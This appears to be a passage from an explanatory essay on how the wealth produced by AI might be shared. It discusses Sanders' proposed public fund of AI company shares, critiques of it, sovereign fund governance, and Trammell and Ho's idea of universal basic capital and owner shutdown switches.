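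Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund of this kind for the United States. The leading AI companies would give it half of their shares in a one-time transfer, and the government would get voting rights and board seats. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, objects that taking shares could discourage the investment AI depends on. Unlike oil in the ground, AI has value only if companies keep improving it. A government that owned a large share of the industry could also use its votes for political purposes.

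The Hoover Institution is also concerned about whether a fund would survive. The US Social Security Act of 1935 planned large reserves, but Congress largely abandoned that plan within four years. Canada protects its national pension fund better. An independent board runs the investments, and changing the rules requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Guyana's parliament, by contrast, could relax the limit on oil fund withdrawals with an ordinary majority.

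Even a well-managed fund gives the government money that does not depend on taxpayers, which is the condition rentier-state theory warns about. Rules that limit politicians' control over the investments also limit voters' influence over them. Norwegians can influence their fund because they elect the parliament that controls it. If they lost that power, the fund would support a government they had not elected.

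Giving people their own shares, which Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, would reduce this risk. Dividends would go directly to citizens, so a minister could not cut off a critic's income by stopping a payment. People would have an independent livelihood, somewhat like a Timorese farmer's, and could fund newspapers or opposition parties. The state would also have millions of shareholders to tax, although companies could withhold the tax before paying dividends, as employers do with wages.

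Citizens might sell their shares when they needed money, and a few rich buyers could end up owning most of them. A government could ban sales, but that would give people less control over their property. Trammell and Ho also consider giving people cash, which they could use to buy whatever shares they choose. They give three reasons why the state might provide control over capital itself: people may save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else's freedom, and the state might do it more cheaply than millions of people acting separately.

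Shareholders have less power than striking workers. A strike can stop production, while selling a share only changes who receives the dividend. Millions of small shareholders could vote to replace a company's directors if their shares carried votes and somebody organized the owners. They would also need courts to enforce those votes against the directors, and perhaps against the government.

The most extreme proposal, from Trammell and Ho, would give owners something closer to the power to strike by fitting equipment with a switch that lets each owner shut down or even destroy their part of it. They offer this mainly to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge the immense risks to vital infrastructure. Even a working switch might not be enough. Kuwait's oil workers cut production by more than half in a 2016 strike but did not win their demands.
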